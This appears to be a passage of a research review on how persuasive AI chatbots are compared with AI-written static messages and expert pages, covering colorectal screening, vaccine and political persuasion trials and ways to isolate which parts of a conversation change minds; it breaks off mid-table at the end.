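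Video may affect intentions more than knowledge. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, used either an animation or a set of images to teach Australian adults to be careful about asking ChatGPT health questions. For higher-risk questions, intention to ask ChatGPT averaged 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images. The difference is small, but it suggests that a trial comparing a chatbot with a page cannot replace one comparing a chatbot with a video.

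A fair trial of a chatbot against a video would be difficult to design, partly because it is hard to match the time each person spends. Average times are easy to match. In the Penn trial, the default chatbot wrote 821 words to the average parent in a conversation of about five minutes, and a video narrated at a typical 150 words a minute would cover that many words in about five and a half. But one parent may have a single question and leave the chat after three minutes, while another stays for ten. The video runs for the same time for both, at a pace neither chose, and going back over a difficult sentence is more trouble than scrolling up in a chat.

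Narration and emotion are even harder to match. A video can show a pediatrician whom parents trust, or a woman describing her treatment for cervical cancer. A text chatbot can report that woman's story, but it has no face or voice, and telling the story as its own would be deceptive. If the video had a larger effect on beliefs, that might be because of the woman rather than the format. Removing her would make the two conditions more alike, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for making a video.

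A fixed running time also has practical advantages. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million people in the advertising slot before YouTube videos. Viewers did not have to look for the material or type anything, whereas a chatbot reaches only people who are willing to start a conversation. Video loses much of that reach when people must choose to watch it, as happened with the video link in the UCLA Health reminders.

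One workable design would use a single script about a vaccine. Some people would read it, some would watch a narrator deliver it, and some would talk to a chatbot restricted to the facts in it. A fourth group would talk to the same chatbot through an avatar with the narrator's face and voice. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of adding a narrator to the text, and comparing the second and fourth would show the effect of letting the narrator respond to people.

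## One AI-written message against a conversation

If one AI-written page changes people's intentions as much as a conversation with a chatbot does, a health agency could have an expert check the page once before sending it out, which is simpler than supervising a live chatbot. *Effect of Static vs. Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats in the colorectal trial discussed earlier. No other published health trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a single AI-written message or an AI dialogue.

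### The four groups

The 915 participants were Americans aged 45 to 75 from an online panel who had never had colorectal cancer screening, or were unsure whether they had. About two-thirds had never discussed screening with a doctor. Their intention scores averaged 32 for taking a stool test within twelve months and 31 for having a colonoscopy. For a stool test, people collect a sample at home every one to three years, and a lab checks it for blood or abnormal DNA. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera after the patient empties it with laxatives. If the result is normal, the next colonoscopy is due ten years later.

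Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their assigned material. The control group read the story about a cat and a dog. The expert group read a 642-word patient page from the medical journal *JAMA* about the official US screening recommendations. The page describes the tests, their benefits and their harms, and does not favour one test over another.

People in the AI-message group read a pamphlet written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The prompt specified a persuasive text of 642 words and included the full text of the *JAMA* page. It also listed the reader's age, gender, education, political leaning, type of community, self-rated health and time since last seeing a doctor. One pamphlet, for a conservative 48-year-old man in a suburb, presented screening as part of looking after his family and had a section headed "Conservative Values".

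The chatbot group talked with GPT-4.1, which received the same personal details. It was prompted to use motivational interviewing to persuade people to get screened, and the prompt included a ten-step guide to the method.

### Effects on intentions

This table shows how much higher each group's final scores were than the control group's, after adjustment for baseline scores. Cohen's d uses the residual standard deviation, which was 21.5 points for stool tests and 17.0 for colonoscopy. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets were calculated from the published standard errors.

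| Group | Stool test, d | Stool test, points | Colonoscopy, d | Colonoscopy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.64 | 13.8 (9.8 to 17.7) | 0.27 | 4.6 (1.3 to 7.8) |
| AI message | 0.60 | 12.9 (9.2 to 16.5) | 0.34 | 5.9 (3.0 to 8.7) |
| Expert page | 0.35 | 7.5 (4.4 to 10.7) | 0.31 | 5.3 (2.9 to 7.7) |

For stool tests, the AI message was 5.3 points ahead of the expert page (p = 0.01) and the chatbot was 6.2 points ahead. The message's lead was less certain when the researchers compared raw changes instead, falling to 4.2 points with an interval that just reached zero.

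The pattern is similar for the share of people whose scores rose above 50. Among those who started at 50 or below for stool tests, the published odds imply that about 7% of the control group, 15% of the expert-page group and a little over a quarter of each AI group ended above 50.

For colonoscopy, the two AI formats and the expert page worked about equally well. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI persuades best when a test is unfamiliar and easy to do, because many people know little about stool tests but have settled fears about colonoscopy.

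The wording of the AI messages is another possible explanation. By GPT-4.1's own ratings, the pamphlets consistently stressed non-invasive choices and the ease of stool tests, whereas the expert page was neutral. The pamphlets may have raised intentions for stool tests more because they promoted them more. Someone who decides to take a stool test also has less reason to plan a colonoscopy, since the two are alternatives, so a small rise in colonoscopy scores need not mean that the material failed. A question about getting screened by any method would have avoided this problem.

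Both AI formats left people more comfortable discussing screening with a doctor than the expert page did. On a 0-to-100 scale, the chatbot group averaged 78 and the AI-message group 77, compared with 71 for the expert page and 70 for the control group. People rated the chatbot the most empathetic, at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the AI message and 2.5 for the expert page. As in the HPV trial, the higher empathy rating did not come with a detectable gain in persuasion.

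### Whether the two AI formats are equivalent

The chatbot scored 0.9 points higher than the AI message for stool tests and 1.3 points lower for colonoscopy. Neither difference was close to statistical significance. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Sehgal and colleagues suggested that short tailored messages may be "more scalable and clinically viable" than chatbots. In the revised version, they wrote only that they had not detected a difference, and they added the equivalence test described earlier, with margins of 0.20 residual standard deviations.

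| Outcome | Chatbot minus AI message | 95% interval | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test | 0.9 | −3.8 to 5.6 | −3.1 to 4.8 | ±4.3 |
| Colonoscopy | −1.3 | −5.1 to 2.5 | −4.5 to 1.9 | ±3.4 |

Both 90% intervals extend past the margin at one end, so the test did not establish equivalence. For stool tests, the data rule out the chatbot being more than 4.3 points worse than the message (p = 0.015), but not more than 4.3 points better (p = 0.077). For colonoscopy, they rule out the chatbot being more than 3.4 points better (p = 0.008), but not more than 3.4 points worse (p = 0.14).

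The colonoscopy result is useful even though it doesn't establish equivalence. An agency that would pay for a chatbot only if it added at least 3.4 points to what a good AI-written page achieves now has a reason not to buy one to promote colonoscopy. For stool tests, a gain of that size is still possible.

The trial was too small to compare the two AI formats. The researchers planned for 1,096 people but stopped short because recruitment was difficult. Reaching that number would not have helped much, because they chose it to detect a small difference somewhere among four groups, not between the two AI formats. With the groups they had, the chatbot would have needed a true lead of nearly 7 points for stool tests to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the AI message's lead over the expert page. If the formats are equally effective, showing this with the same margins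 would take roughly 600 people in each group, and the trial had only 220 in one and 216 in the other.

Evidence from other subjects is also too imprecise to show whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compared seven experiments in which a model wrote a single message with five in which it held a conversation. The standardised effect was 0.05 lower for single messages, with an interval from 0.20 lower to 0.10 higher. These effects compare models with human persuaders, so they also depend on how persuasive the humans were. The closest parallel is the research on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the facts*, where a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

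### What differed between the groups

Apart from the minimum time, the materials differed in several ways at once.

| | Expert page | AI message | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Inform | Persuade | Persuade |
| Used personal details | No | Yes | Yes |
| Words read | 642 | About 642 | 1,226 on average |
| Average time | 3 min 37 s | 3 min 33 s | 6 min 33 s |
| Readers knew an AI wrote it | Not applicable | No | Yes |

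Chatbot users spent three minutes longer than readers of the AI message and saw nearly twice as many words, though they typed only 88 words each on average. The chatbot did not increase willingness to get screened more than the message did, even though the extra time and text may have given it an advantage.

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI may have hurt it, since the AI label made messages less popular in the study by Karinshak and colleagues. But the researchers also introduced the chatbot as neutral and non-judgmental, which may have helped it, as in the HPV trial. A fairer comparison would give readers of the pamphlet the same introduction.

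It is even harder to explain why the AI message beat the expert page for stool tests. The two differed in author, purpose and degree of tailoring, and any of these could be responsible. Sehgal and colleagues emphasise the tailoring, but nobody in the trial read an untailored persuasive AI message. A doctor asked to write a persuasive page might also have done better than the 642-word *JAMA* page, part of which covers the risks of bleeding and infection.

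The pamphlets' content gives some reason to doubt that tailoring produced most of their effect. GPT-4.1 rated how heavily each pamphlet used 49 strategies, from 0 to 3. Nearly all scored the maximum for addressing the reader directly and for stressing personal agency, neither of which requires knowing anything about the reader. Appeals to the reader's age, which do require personal information, also scored high, averaging 2.8, but appeals to rural or urban identity averaged only 1.0. GPT-4.1 also wrote the pamphlets, so its ratings are a rough guide.

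A health system could use such messages more easily if they did not need tailoring. A clinic knows its patients' ages but usually not their politics, and patients might object to a letter from their doctor about conservative values. Sehgal and colleagues propose writing a set of messages in advance for common types of patient and having experts check them. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the trial's pamphlets and found them all accurate and clinically appropriate. But the pamphlets were written at about a ninth-grade reading level, above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends.

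### Motivational interviewing by chatbot

The main tools of motivational interviewing are open questions and reflections, according to *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026). A reflection restates what the client has said, sometimes with the feeling behind it. The therapist also affirms the client's strengths and freedom to choose, and avoids confrontation and persuasion, which can make people defensive.

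In the examples from the guide in the colorectal chatbot's prompt, a counsellor might ask someone to rate how important screening is to them from 0 to 10. If the answer is 4, the counsellor asks why it is not lower, so the person ends up giving arguments for screening instead of against it. The counsellor asks whether the person wants information before giving it, and afterwards asks what they think of it. The conversation ends with a specific plan, such as which test to take and when.

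The prompt also told the model to "effectively persuade" people, although the method avoids persuasion. The researchers analysed the chatbot's turns with BOLT, a system that automatically classifies what a counsellor does in each turn. The chatbot asked for concrete details in 80% of its turns and taught people something in 65%. It brought out people's values in only 4% and asked them to expand on their own perspective in 1%. Apart from its questions, it mostly gave health information.

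In one published conversation, a chatbot's answers gave a participant reasons not to get screened for colorectal cancer. The participant asked how common the disease is, whether it runs in families and which habits raise the risk. The answers left them "even more confident" that their own risk was very low, since they exercised, ate well and did not smoke. Later they mentioned that a doctor had recommended an exam a couple of years earlier, and the chatbot asked what had prevented it. They came to prefer a stool test to a colonoscopy, but near the end they still did not think being tested was very important for them.

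The trial therefore compared a pamphlet with a chatbot that mostly taught. This makes the trial weak evidence about motivational interviewing, which might do better or worse than teaching. A proper test would first check that the chatbot follows the method, ideally by having trained people use an established coding system to score its conversations, and then compare it with a chatbot that gives the same facts without using the method.

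Other projects have come closer to motivational interviewing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for smokers, developed with clinicians and tested on 106 people. An automated assessment found that 98% of what it wrote met the standards of motivational interviewing, a higher share than for human counsellors, but participants rated it as less empathetic than human counsellors typically are. The team measured smokers' confidence in their ability to quit, both before the conversation and a week later, but this does not show what a static message would have achieved.

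A model can also follow motivational interviewing sentence by sentence without counselling well overall. *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies with therapists'. According to a press notice about the study, the models could produce appropriate replies in the right style, but had limitations in coherence and did not fully match the therapists' manner.

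Research on smoking hints at which parts of motivational interviewing matter. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* describes a chatbot that increased smokers' belief in their ability to quit just by asking open questions. Adding reflections written by ChatGPT improved their readiness to quit and made the chatbot seem more empathetic. If that finding holds up, reflections would be an advantage of conversation over a pamphlet, which can't respond to what a reader says.

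The Hong Kong trial in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* compared a motivational interviewing chatbot with government web pages in 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About half spent an hour a week for five weeks on web lessons and conversations with the chatbot, while the others received weekly links to the government pages. The trial found no significant effect on hesitancy, its primary outcome, but readiness to be vaccinated was higher in the chatbot group afterwards (d = 0.52).

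The lessons alone could have produced that gain, so it is difficult to credit it to the conversations. The researchers also removed the "30% top outliers" before the analysis, which makes the size of the effect hard to trust. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI systems for motivational interviewing and describes their faithfulness to the method and their effect on behaviour as open questions.

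### Who responded to the chatbot

The colorectal chatbot and the AI message had nearly the same overall effect, but their effects may have differed between people. The researchers tested 12 characteristics that might explain such differences, and trust in the CDC stood out. The chatbot raised stool-test intentions most among people who trusted the CDC least, while the AI message did slightly better among those who trusted it more.

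| Trust in the CDC | Chatbot's effect on stool-test intention | AI message's effect |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 21 points | 11 points |
| One standard deviation above average | 8 points | 15 points |

These figures follow from the published regression, which assumes the effect changes steadily with trust. The chatbot pattern remained significant after correction for multiple tests and also appeared for colonoscopy. If the pattern is real, an agency should send most people the page and offer the chatbot to those who distrust official sources.

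But the analysis was exploratory, and other evidence conflicts with it. In the study of 743 vaccine skeptics described earlier, ChatGPT had only a limited effect on people who mistrusted institutions. The different health topics may explain the conflict. Someone can distrust the CDC because of its advice on vaccines but not object to cancer screening, which would make them easier to persuade about a stool test than about a vaccine.

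The estimated effects also varied with whether people had ever discussed screening with a doctor. Among those who had not, the chatbot raised stool-test intentions by an estimated 19 points and the AI message by 16. Among everyone else, the estimates were 3 points for the chatbot and 7 for the message. This pattern is consistent with both formats working mainly by telling people about a test they had not considered.

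### Missing answers and completed screening

Dropout does not explain why the chatbot and the AI message had similar effects. The stool-test effects were 12.9 points for the chatbot and 11.9 for the AI message when the 45 people who did not finish were counted as unchanged from baseline.

The exclusions are a bigger concern, because the researchers left out anyone who failed either of two attention checks, one of which came after the intervention. If a six-minute conversation tired people more than a three-minute page, this rule could have removed different kinds of people from each group. Adding back the 45 people does not fix this, because they had passed the other requirements.

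The trial measured intentions once, immediately after the intervention, and did not track whether anyone completed screening. A five-point lead for the AI message at that point might be gone a month later, or the chatbot might have the more lasting effect.

Personalised messages do not reliably increase screening. ACP's *CRC screening completion not improved by personalizing risk info* (2025) describes a trial at 41 American clinics in which personalised information about patients' risk had no apparent effect on completed colorectal screening after six months. Cavallo's *Study Finds Personalized Risk Messages Had No Effect* (2025) reports that stool testing increased in one of the trial's two health systems. The trial's messages gave patients an estimate of their risk, whereas GPT-4.1's pamphlets appealed to readers' identity and responsibilities, so the result may not apply to the pamphlets.

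Simple reminders have done better. In a trial at community clinics in Texas and California, weekly text messages over three weeks increased the share of patients who completed screening within 90 days (AJMC, 2026). Sehgal and colleagues suggest that health systems could enclose printed AI-written messages with mailed stool-test kits. A clinic could randomly enclose either the message or a chatbot link and count how many kits are returned in each group.

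## Conversation against static text outside health

None of the HPV and colorectal trials was precise enough to show whether a conversation persuades people a few points more than static text does. Researchers have tested the same question on political views and conspiracy theories, sometimes with far larger samples or with static texts that match the conversation more closely. Their results may not apply to health. Someone may have held a view on immigration for years as part of their politics, and changing it in a survey has few practical consequences, whereas a parent may know little about the HPV vaccine but has to decide whether to vaccinate a child.

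### Experiments that favoured conversation

The largest comparison concerns political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. A language model argued for an assigned position, and people rated their agreement in percentage points before and after. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than GPT-4o's message did, an advantage of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10.

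The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. Participants could leave after two turns for the same pay, but they stayed for seven on average. Holding people's attention is an advantage of conversation, but the experiments cannot show whether nine minutes of reading would have worked as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute persuasion mainly to the amount of information in a conversation. They counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and compared eight ways of prompting the models. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. If facts account for most of the persuasion, part of conversation's advantage over static text may come from the text being short, since a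 longer text could hold more facts.

This does not seem to be the whole explanation. At 0.3 points per claim, a 3-point lead would take about ten extra claims, but the average conversation across all the models contained fewer than six. However, that average includes weaker models, and the 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts, not from adding facts one at a time.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which conversation also did better than static text. The researchers recruited Americans within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second already suspected a conspiracy, and described it in their own words. Some then talked with a model that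 tried to weaken that belief. Others read a list of the facts known at the time, and a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

In the Trump experiment, participants' belief in their own theory was 5.60 points lower on a 0-to-100 scale after the conversation than after the list (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 9.72). In the Kirk experiment, it was 6.48 points lower (3.43 to 9.52). Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation lowered belief by 6.95 and 7.48 points, so the list itself lowered it by only about 1 point in each experiment.

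The list could include few facts, at least in the first experiment, because the public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump. The model also had few facts, but it could do more than recite them. It relied less on evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and it more often urged caution while so little was known, asked people what would change their minds and pointed them to credible sources. A well-written static page could also have done much of this.

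Conversation's advantage was less consistent when everyone answered the same questions. Belief in a cover-up was 5.92 points lower after the conversation than after the list in the Kirk experiment, but only 3.20 points lower in the Trump experiment, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Trust in the official explanation was not detectably higher after the conversation than after the list in either experiment. The researchers surveyed people again one to two months later, but they combined the list readers with the control group, so the follow-up cannot show whether the conversation's advantage over the list lasted.

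A static text does much better when it addresses what the reader believes. In the second study of *Just the facts*, 364 people described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, then read a single message from GPT-5.2 about it. Another 336 discussed their theory with the same model. The single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, whereas the fact lists about the shootings had less than 20%. Part of that difference may be because the lists set out facts while the single messages argued against a theory.

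### Experiments that found little or no difference

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to do better than a single message. They ran one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on political topics in schools. GPT-4 argued against people's starting views in one of four ways:

- a generic message
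- a message adapted to the person's background
- a six-turn conversation in which it made its case
- a six-turn motivational interview

The researchers predicted that the effects would increase in that order. But the two messages and the first kind of conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview often had the weakest effect, and it had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration. Effects were typically between 2.5 and 4 percentage points.

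This was a fairly close comparison. GPT-4o reduced each text or conversation to a one-sentence argument, and these arguments overlapped heavily across the four groups. No text or conversation took more than a few minutes.

But because the effects were small, any difference between formats would probably be small too. If conversation had the same relative advantage as in the British experiments, it would lead by only about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. A 3-point lead is therefore unlikely, but their experiments could have missed a relative advantage of 40%.

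In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) matched the content of the text and the conversation more deliberately. GPT-4o wrote articles warning American voters about false rumours, such as the claim that non-citizens' votes were deciding elections. A chatbot then used the same articles, plus some facts from a government agency, to take people through the rumours one by one. The control groups read or chatted about other voting topics. Afterwards, everyone read two published articles that spread the rumours and rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with them.

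The 5,432 participants were registered voters, surveyed in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Across both formats, the warnings lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and 0.20 points after the election. The articles lowered agreement about as much as the chatbot, although the researchers had predicted a stronger effect from the chatbot. The chatbot had larger estimated effects than the articles on trust in the election.

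The comparison between formats is much less precise than you would expect from the size of the study, because only 624 people were in the article groups. Judging by the standard error of the overall effect, the true gap would have to be nearly half a point, which is more than the average effect of the warnings, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So although the study is good evidence that the warnings worked, it is weak evidence that the formats worked equally well.

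In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 266 Americans each to give an opinion on one of 50 controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some participants then read a statement arguing the opposite and could search the web for more. Others debated GPT-4o, which in some cases had access to their personal details. All participants had to spend at least ten minutes on the task.

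| Group | Average change of opinion, 5-point scale |
|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 |

The 0.12-point difference in favor of the standard chatbot was far from statistically significant (p = 0.48). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 points in favor of the statement to 0.46 in favor of the chatbot, or from a 29% disadvantage to a 62% advantage for the chatbot. The measure also counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who became more certain of their original view.

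By the end of the debate, the chatbot's own position had shifted by an average of 1.2 points on the same scale, mostly towards the participant's view. A printed statement cannot shift in this way. The result might have been different with a chatbot that held its position.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in Hebrew with 200 people. They answered five yes-or-no questions on subjects such as taxing fatty food. Some discussed the questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 chatbot. Others read one paragraph on each question, written by a person or a model.

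People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking with the chatbot (48 of 250) and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs (46 of 250). With human partners, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%. Reading took much less time, so matching the chatbot would be an impressive result for static text if the evidence were stronger. But the study counted any changed answer, even one that moved away from the other side's view. It also had no control group to show how often people change their answers without a message. The difference between the chatbot and its paragraphs has a margin of error of at least ±7 percentage points.

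Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, put the same five facts about recycling or public transport into an essay, a chatbot conversation and a text-based game. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 people in the chatbot group (79%) said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 in the essay group (29%). Four people in each of these groups said they were more likely to act.

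These figures reflect people's own impressions of how they had changed, which can be misleading. The game's players thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, but scored higher on a quiz the next day.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* combines 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found no significant difference between single messages and conversations (p = 0.53), but this is not evidence that a chatbot is no more persuasive than a leaflet.

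Each estimate compares an AI with a human persuader. Suppose that leaflets move people by 4 points and conversations move them by 10, whether the persuader is an AI or a person. The AI's advantage over humans is zero in both formats, so this kind of meta-analysis would show no difference between the formats, even though conversations had two and a half times the effect of leaflets.

None of the seven studies tested both formats. The analysis therefore compares single messages in some studies with conversations in others, and the studies also differed in their models and topics. For example, all four health estimates come from single messages. The paper also counts the estimates inconsistently. Its list of studies has seven for single messages and five for conversations, but its comparison of formats has eight and four.

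When the researchers adjusted for both the model and the subject, single messages trailed conversations by 0.49 standard deviations instead of 0.05. This analysis estimates six coefficients from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it may treat chance patterns as real ones. Because the estimate changes so much with the choice of analysis, neither version is a sound basis for choosing between a chatbot and a page of text.

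### Length, tailoring and time

The experiments that tested both formats are more useful. This table leaves out the essay and game study, which was very small.

| Study | Static text | Conversation's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 200-word argument | 41% and 52% |
| Costello and colleagues | List of known facts | 5.6 and 6.5 points, when the list's own effect was about 1 point |
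| *Just the facts* | One message about the person's own theory | About 27%, with an interval from −1% to 72% |
| Argyle and colleagues | One message on a policy | None detected |
| Linegar and colleagues | Article about the same rumours | None detected for belief in rumours |
| Jiang and colleagues | Opposing statement, for at least 10 minutes | About 16%, with an interval from −29% to 62% |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | 19.2% of answers changed, compared with 18.4% |

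The length of the static text does not explain the pattern well. Conversation beat a 200-word message in the British experiments but had no detectable advantage over single paragraphs in the Hebrew experiment. Length may still matter, since none of these experiments compared a short static text with a long one. The closest evidence is from the first study of *Just the facts*, where roughly halving the length of the chatbot's replies did not substantially weaken its effect. This suggests that relevance can matter more than length, at least for conspiracy theories.

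Tailoring explains more, as long as the text is tailored to what someone believes and not just to who they are. The tailored messages in *Just the facts* came much closer to matching a conversation than the general lists about the shootings did. Argyle and colleagues found no detectable gain from adapting a message to the reader's background. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, even though some of their models also received people's written reasons for their opinions. People who believe in a cover-up may have quite different evidence in mind, so a rebuttal of one person's evidence may be irrelevant to another, whereas opponents of the same policy may find much the same arguments persuasive.

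Differences in time spent fit the results about as well. Conversation had a clear advantage over text in the British experiments, where it lasted about nine times as long as the reading probably did. It had no detectable advantage in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, where both formats were brief, or in the one by Jiang and colleagues, where everyone had to spend at least ten minutes. The Hebrew experiment is an exception, because its conversations took much longer than the reading but changed hardly any more answers. No experiment randomly varied the time, so other differences between the studies could explain this pattern.

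The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Most of the studies that found no difference could easily have missed an advantage of 40%, and the estimate from *Just the facts* is also compatible with one that large. A plausible reading is that a conversation is moderately more persuasive than a single short message, and that only the British experiments were precise enough to show it clearly.

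That would not show how a chatbot compares with a health agency's own web page. The official pages in the Penn HPV trial and the pamphlet in the colorectal trial were about three times as long as the British messages, and people had to spend at least three minutes on them. If length and reading time matter, the 41% and 52% advantages are probably too high for texts like these when people read them properly, but they could be too low for a page that most people skim in twenty seconds.

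## Which part of a conversation changes minds

Assigning someone to a chatbot instead of a leaflet changes at least seven things at once. The person gets different content, and usually more of it. The text may be tailored to their worry, and they choose which questions to ask. They exchange messages with the chatbot, usually spend longer on the task, and believe the words come from an AI rather than a health agency.

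A head-to-head comparison produces one number, the average difference between the two groups, and all seven components contribute to it. If each component is either present or absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. The trial tests two of them, the leaflet with none of the components and the chatbot with all seven. Recruiting more people makes the estimate of the total difference more precise, but it doesn't help show how much each component contributed, because the components always changed together.

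A total effect near zero is just as ambiguous. The default chatbot in the Penn HPV trial did 1.4 points worse than the official text. Perhaps none of its components mattered, or addressing each parent's main worry may have added five points while mistrust of AI took away six.

### A ladder of conditions

Researchers can separate the components by adding conditions between the leaflet and the chatbot, so that neighbouring groups differ in as little as possible.

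| Step | What it adds | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Standard leaflet to generic AI text | The AI's choice of facts and wording | Length and stated source |
| Generic AI text to tailored AI text | Fit to the person | Length and persuasive aim |
| Tailored AI text to yoked transcript | The form of a dialogue | Length and the concern addressed |
| Yoked transcript to live dialogue | Taking part | The words, reading time and stated source |

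A yoked transcript is a record of one participant's live conversation that researchers give to a second participant to read. Both people see the same words, but only the first helped to produce the conversation. If a parent worried about side effects reads a conversation about cost, the transcript adds the dialogue form that the tailored text lacks but loses the tailoring. The researchers would therefore need to pair people who have the same main worry.

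Even live dialogue and reading a transcript differ in two ways, because live participants get answers to their own follow-up questions and also take part in a back-and-forth. Another condition could separate the two by having people write down all their questions at the start and get a single long reply. If that worked as well as the live dialogue, turn-taking would add little beyond letting people tell the model what they want to know.

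Published trials omit several of these conditions. The colorectal trial included an expert page, a tailored AI message and a chatbot, but no generic AI text and no transcript. Jiang and colleagues compared a static statement with a standard chatbot and a personalised one, so they tested tailoring only within a conversation.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Even a complete ladder does not give each component a fixed share of the effect. The numbers in this invented trial are gains in intention scores compared with receiving no message.

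| Invented trial | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 8 |
| Conversation | 6 | 13 |

The tailored conversation is 8 points ahead of the generic text. If the ladder adds tailoring first, tailoring accounts for 3 of those points (from 5 to 8) and conversation for 5 (from 8 to 13). If it adds conversation first, conversation accounts for 1 point (from 5 to 6) and tailoring for 7 (from 6 to 13). Tailoring's share of the effect is therefore 38% or 88%, depending on the order.

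The shares change because the components interact. Tailoring alone adds 3 points to the text's effect and conversation alone adds 1, so without an interaction, adding both would bring the total to 9 points. The actual total is 13, and the extra 4 points appear only when both components are present. In the ladder, those 4 points count toward whichever component is added last.

Components can also overlap. If a tailored text already answers someone's main question, a conversation may add little, and the ladder then attributes most of the effect to whichever component comes first. Averaging over every possible order gives a single split (here, 5 points for tailoring and 3 for conversation), but this split is only a convention. An agency that already has a tailored page needs to know only the step from 8 to 13.

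### The scripted chatbots

Altay and colleagues began this line of research using chatbots that let people choose from prepared questions. *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) reports the French COVID-19 trial described earlier, which had 701 participants. Its chatbot could answer 51 common questions, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Addressing coronavirus vaccine hesitancy*.

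Gavi's *Are chatbots better than humans at fighting vaccine hesitancy?* reports that 145 of the 338 people who used the chatbot had positive attitudes to the vaccines beforehand and 199 did afterwards, a rise of 37%, or 16 percentage points. The share who did not intend to get vaccinated fell from 36% to 29%. The control was a 90-word text, so the trial could not show which component produced the gain.

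Brand and Stafford describe a closer comparison, an experiment by Altay and colleagues on attitudes to genetically modified food. One group read a short description of the technology, and a second read a statement of the scientific consensus. A third saw a full list of common objections with a rebuttal to each, and a fourth used a chatbot to pick the objections that interested them. The chatbot improved attitudes more than the description or the consensus statement did, but no more than the full list.

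People used the choice sensibly, since for three of the four arguments, the best predictor of whether someone picked it was how negative their view on that point had been. Choosing may not have helped because a list of four arguments is short enough to read in full, so everyone who read it came across their own objection. With 50 objections, the full list would be as long as a booklet, and choice might matter much more.

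The British experiment by Brand and Stafford is the most direct test, on a health topic, of whether choosing what to read changes people's minds. Everyone read four prepared dialogues about COVID-19 vaccines, but only half could choose which ones. Everyone also read the same statement about who had written the material and why they should trust it. The researchers had predicted that choice would improve attitudes and intentions and make the material more engaging, but found none of these effects.

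| Number not intending to get vaccinated | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their dialogues (357 people) | 194 | 167 | 7.6 points |
| Got a random selection (359 people) | 189 | 150 | 10.9 points |

The group without a choice did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the statistical model, the odds of a more favourable intention were about 0.8 times as high with a choice as without one (89% interval about 0.6 to 1.2), so a large benefit from choosing is unlikely.

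However, the 20 dialogues covered only five topics: safety, effectiveness, speed of development, trust in the makers, and whether the vaccine was necessary. Each person read four dialogues, all on different topics, so even people given a random selection missed only one topic. The experiment shows that choosing adds little when the default material already covers most common worries. A parent with a rare worry might get more from choosing, or from asking a question nobody had prepared for.

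### Facts, length and persuasive intent

The most thorough attempt to find which part of a language-model conversation changes minds concerns conspiracy theories. In the first study of *Just the facts*, 1,290 Americans each talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers randomly varied the instructions to the model or what people read about the model beforehand. Belief started at about 82 on a 0-to-100 scale.

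| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief, points | 95% interval |
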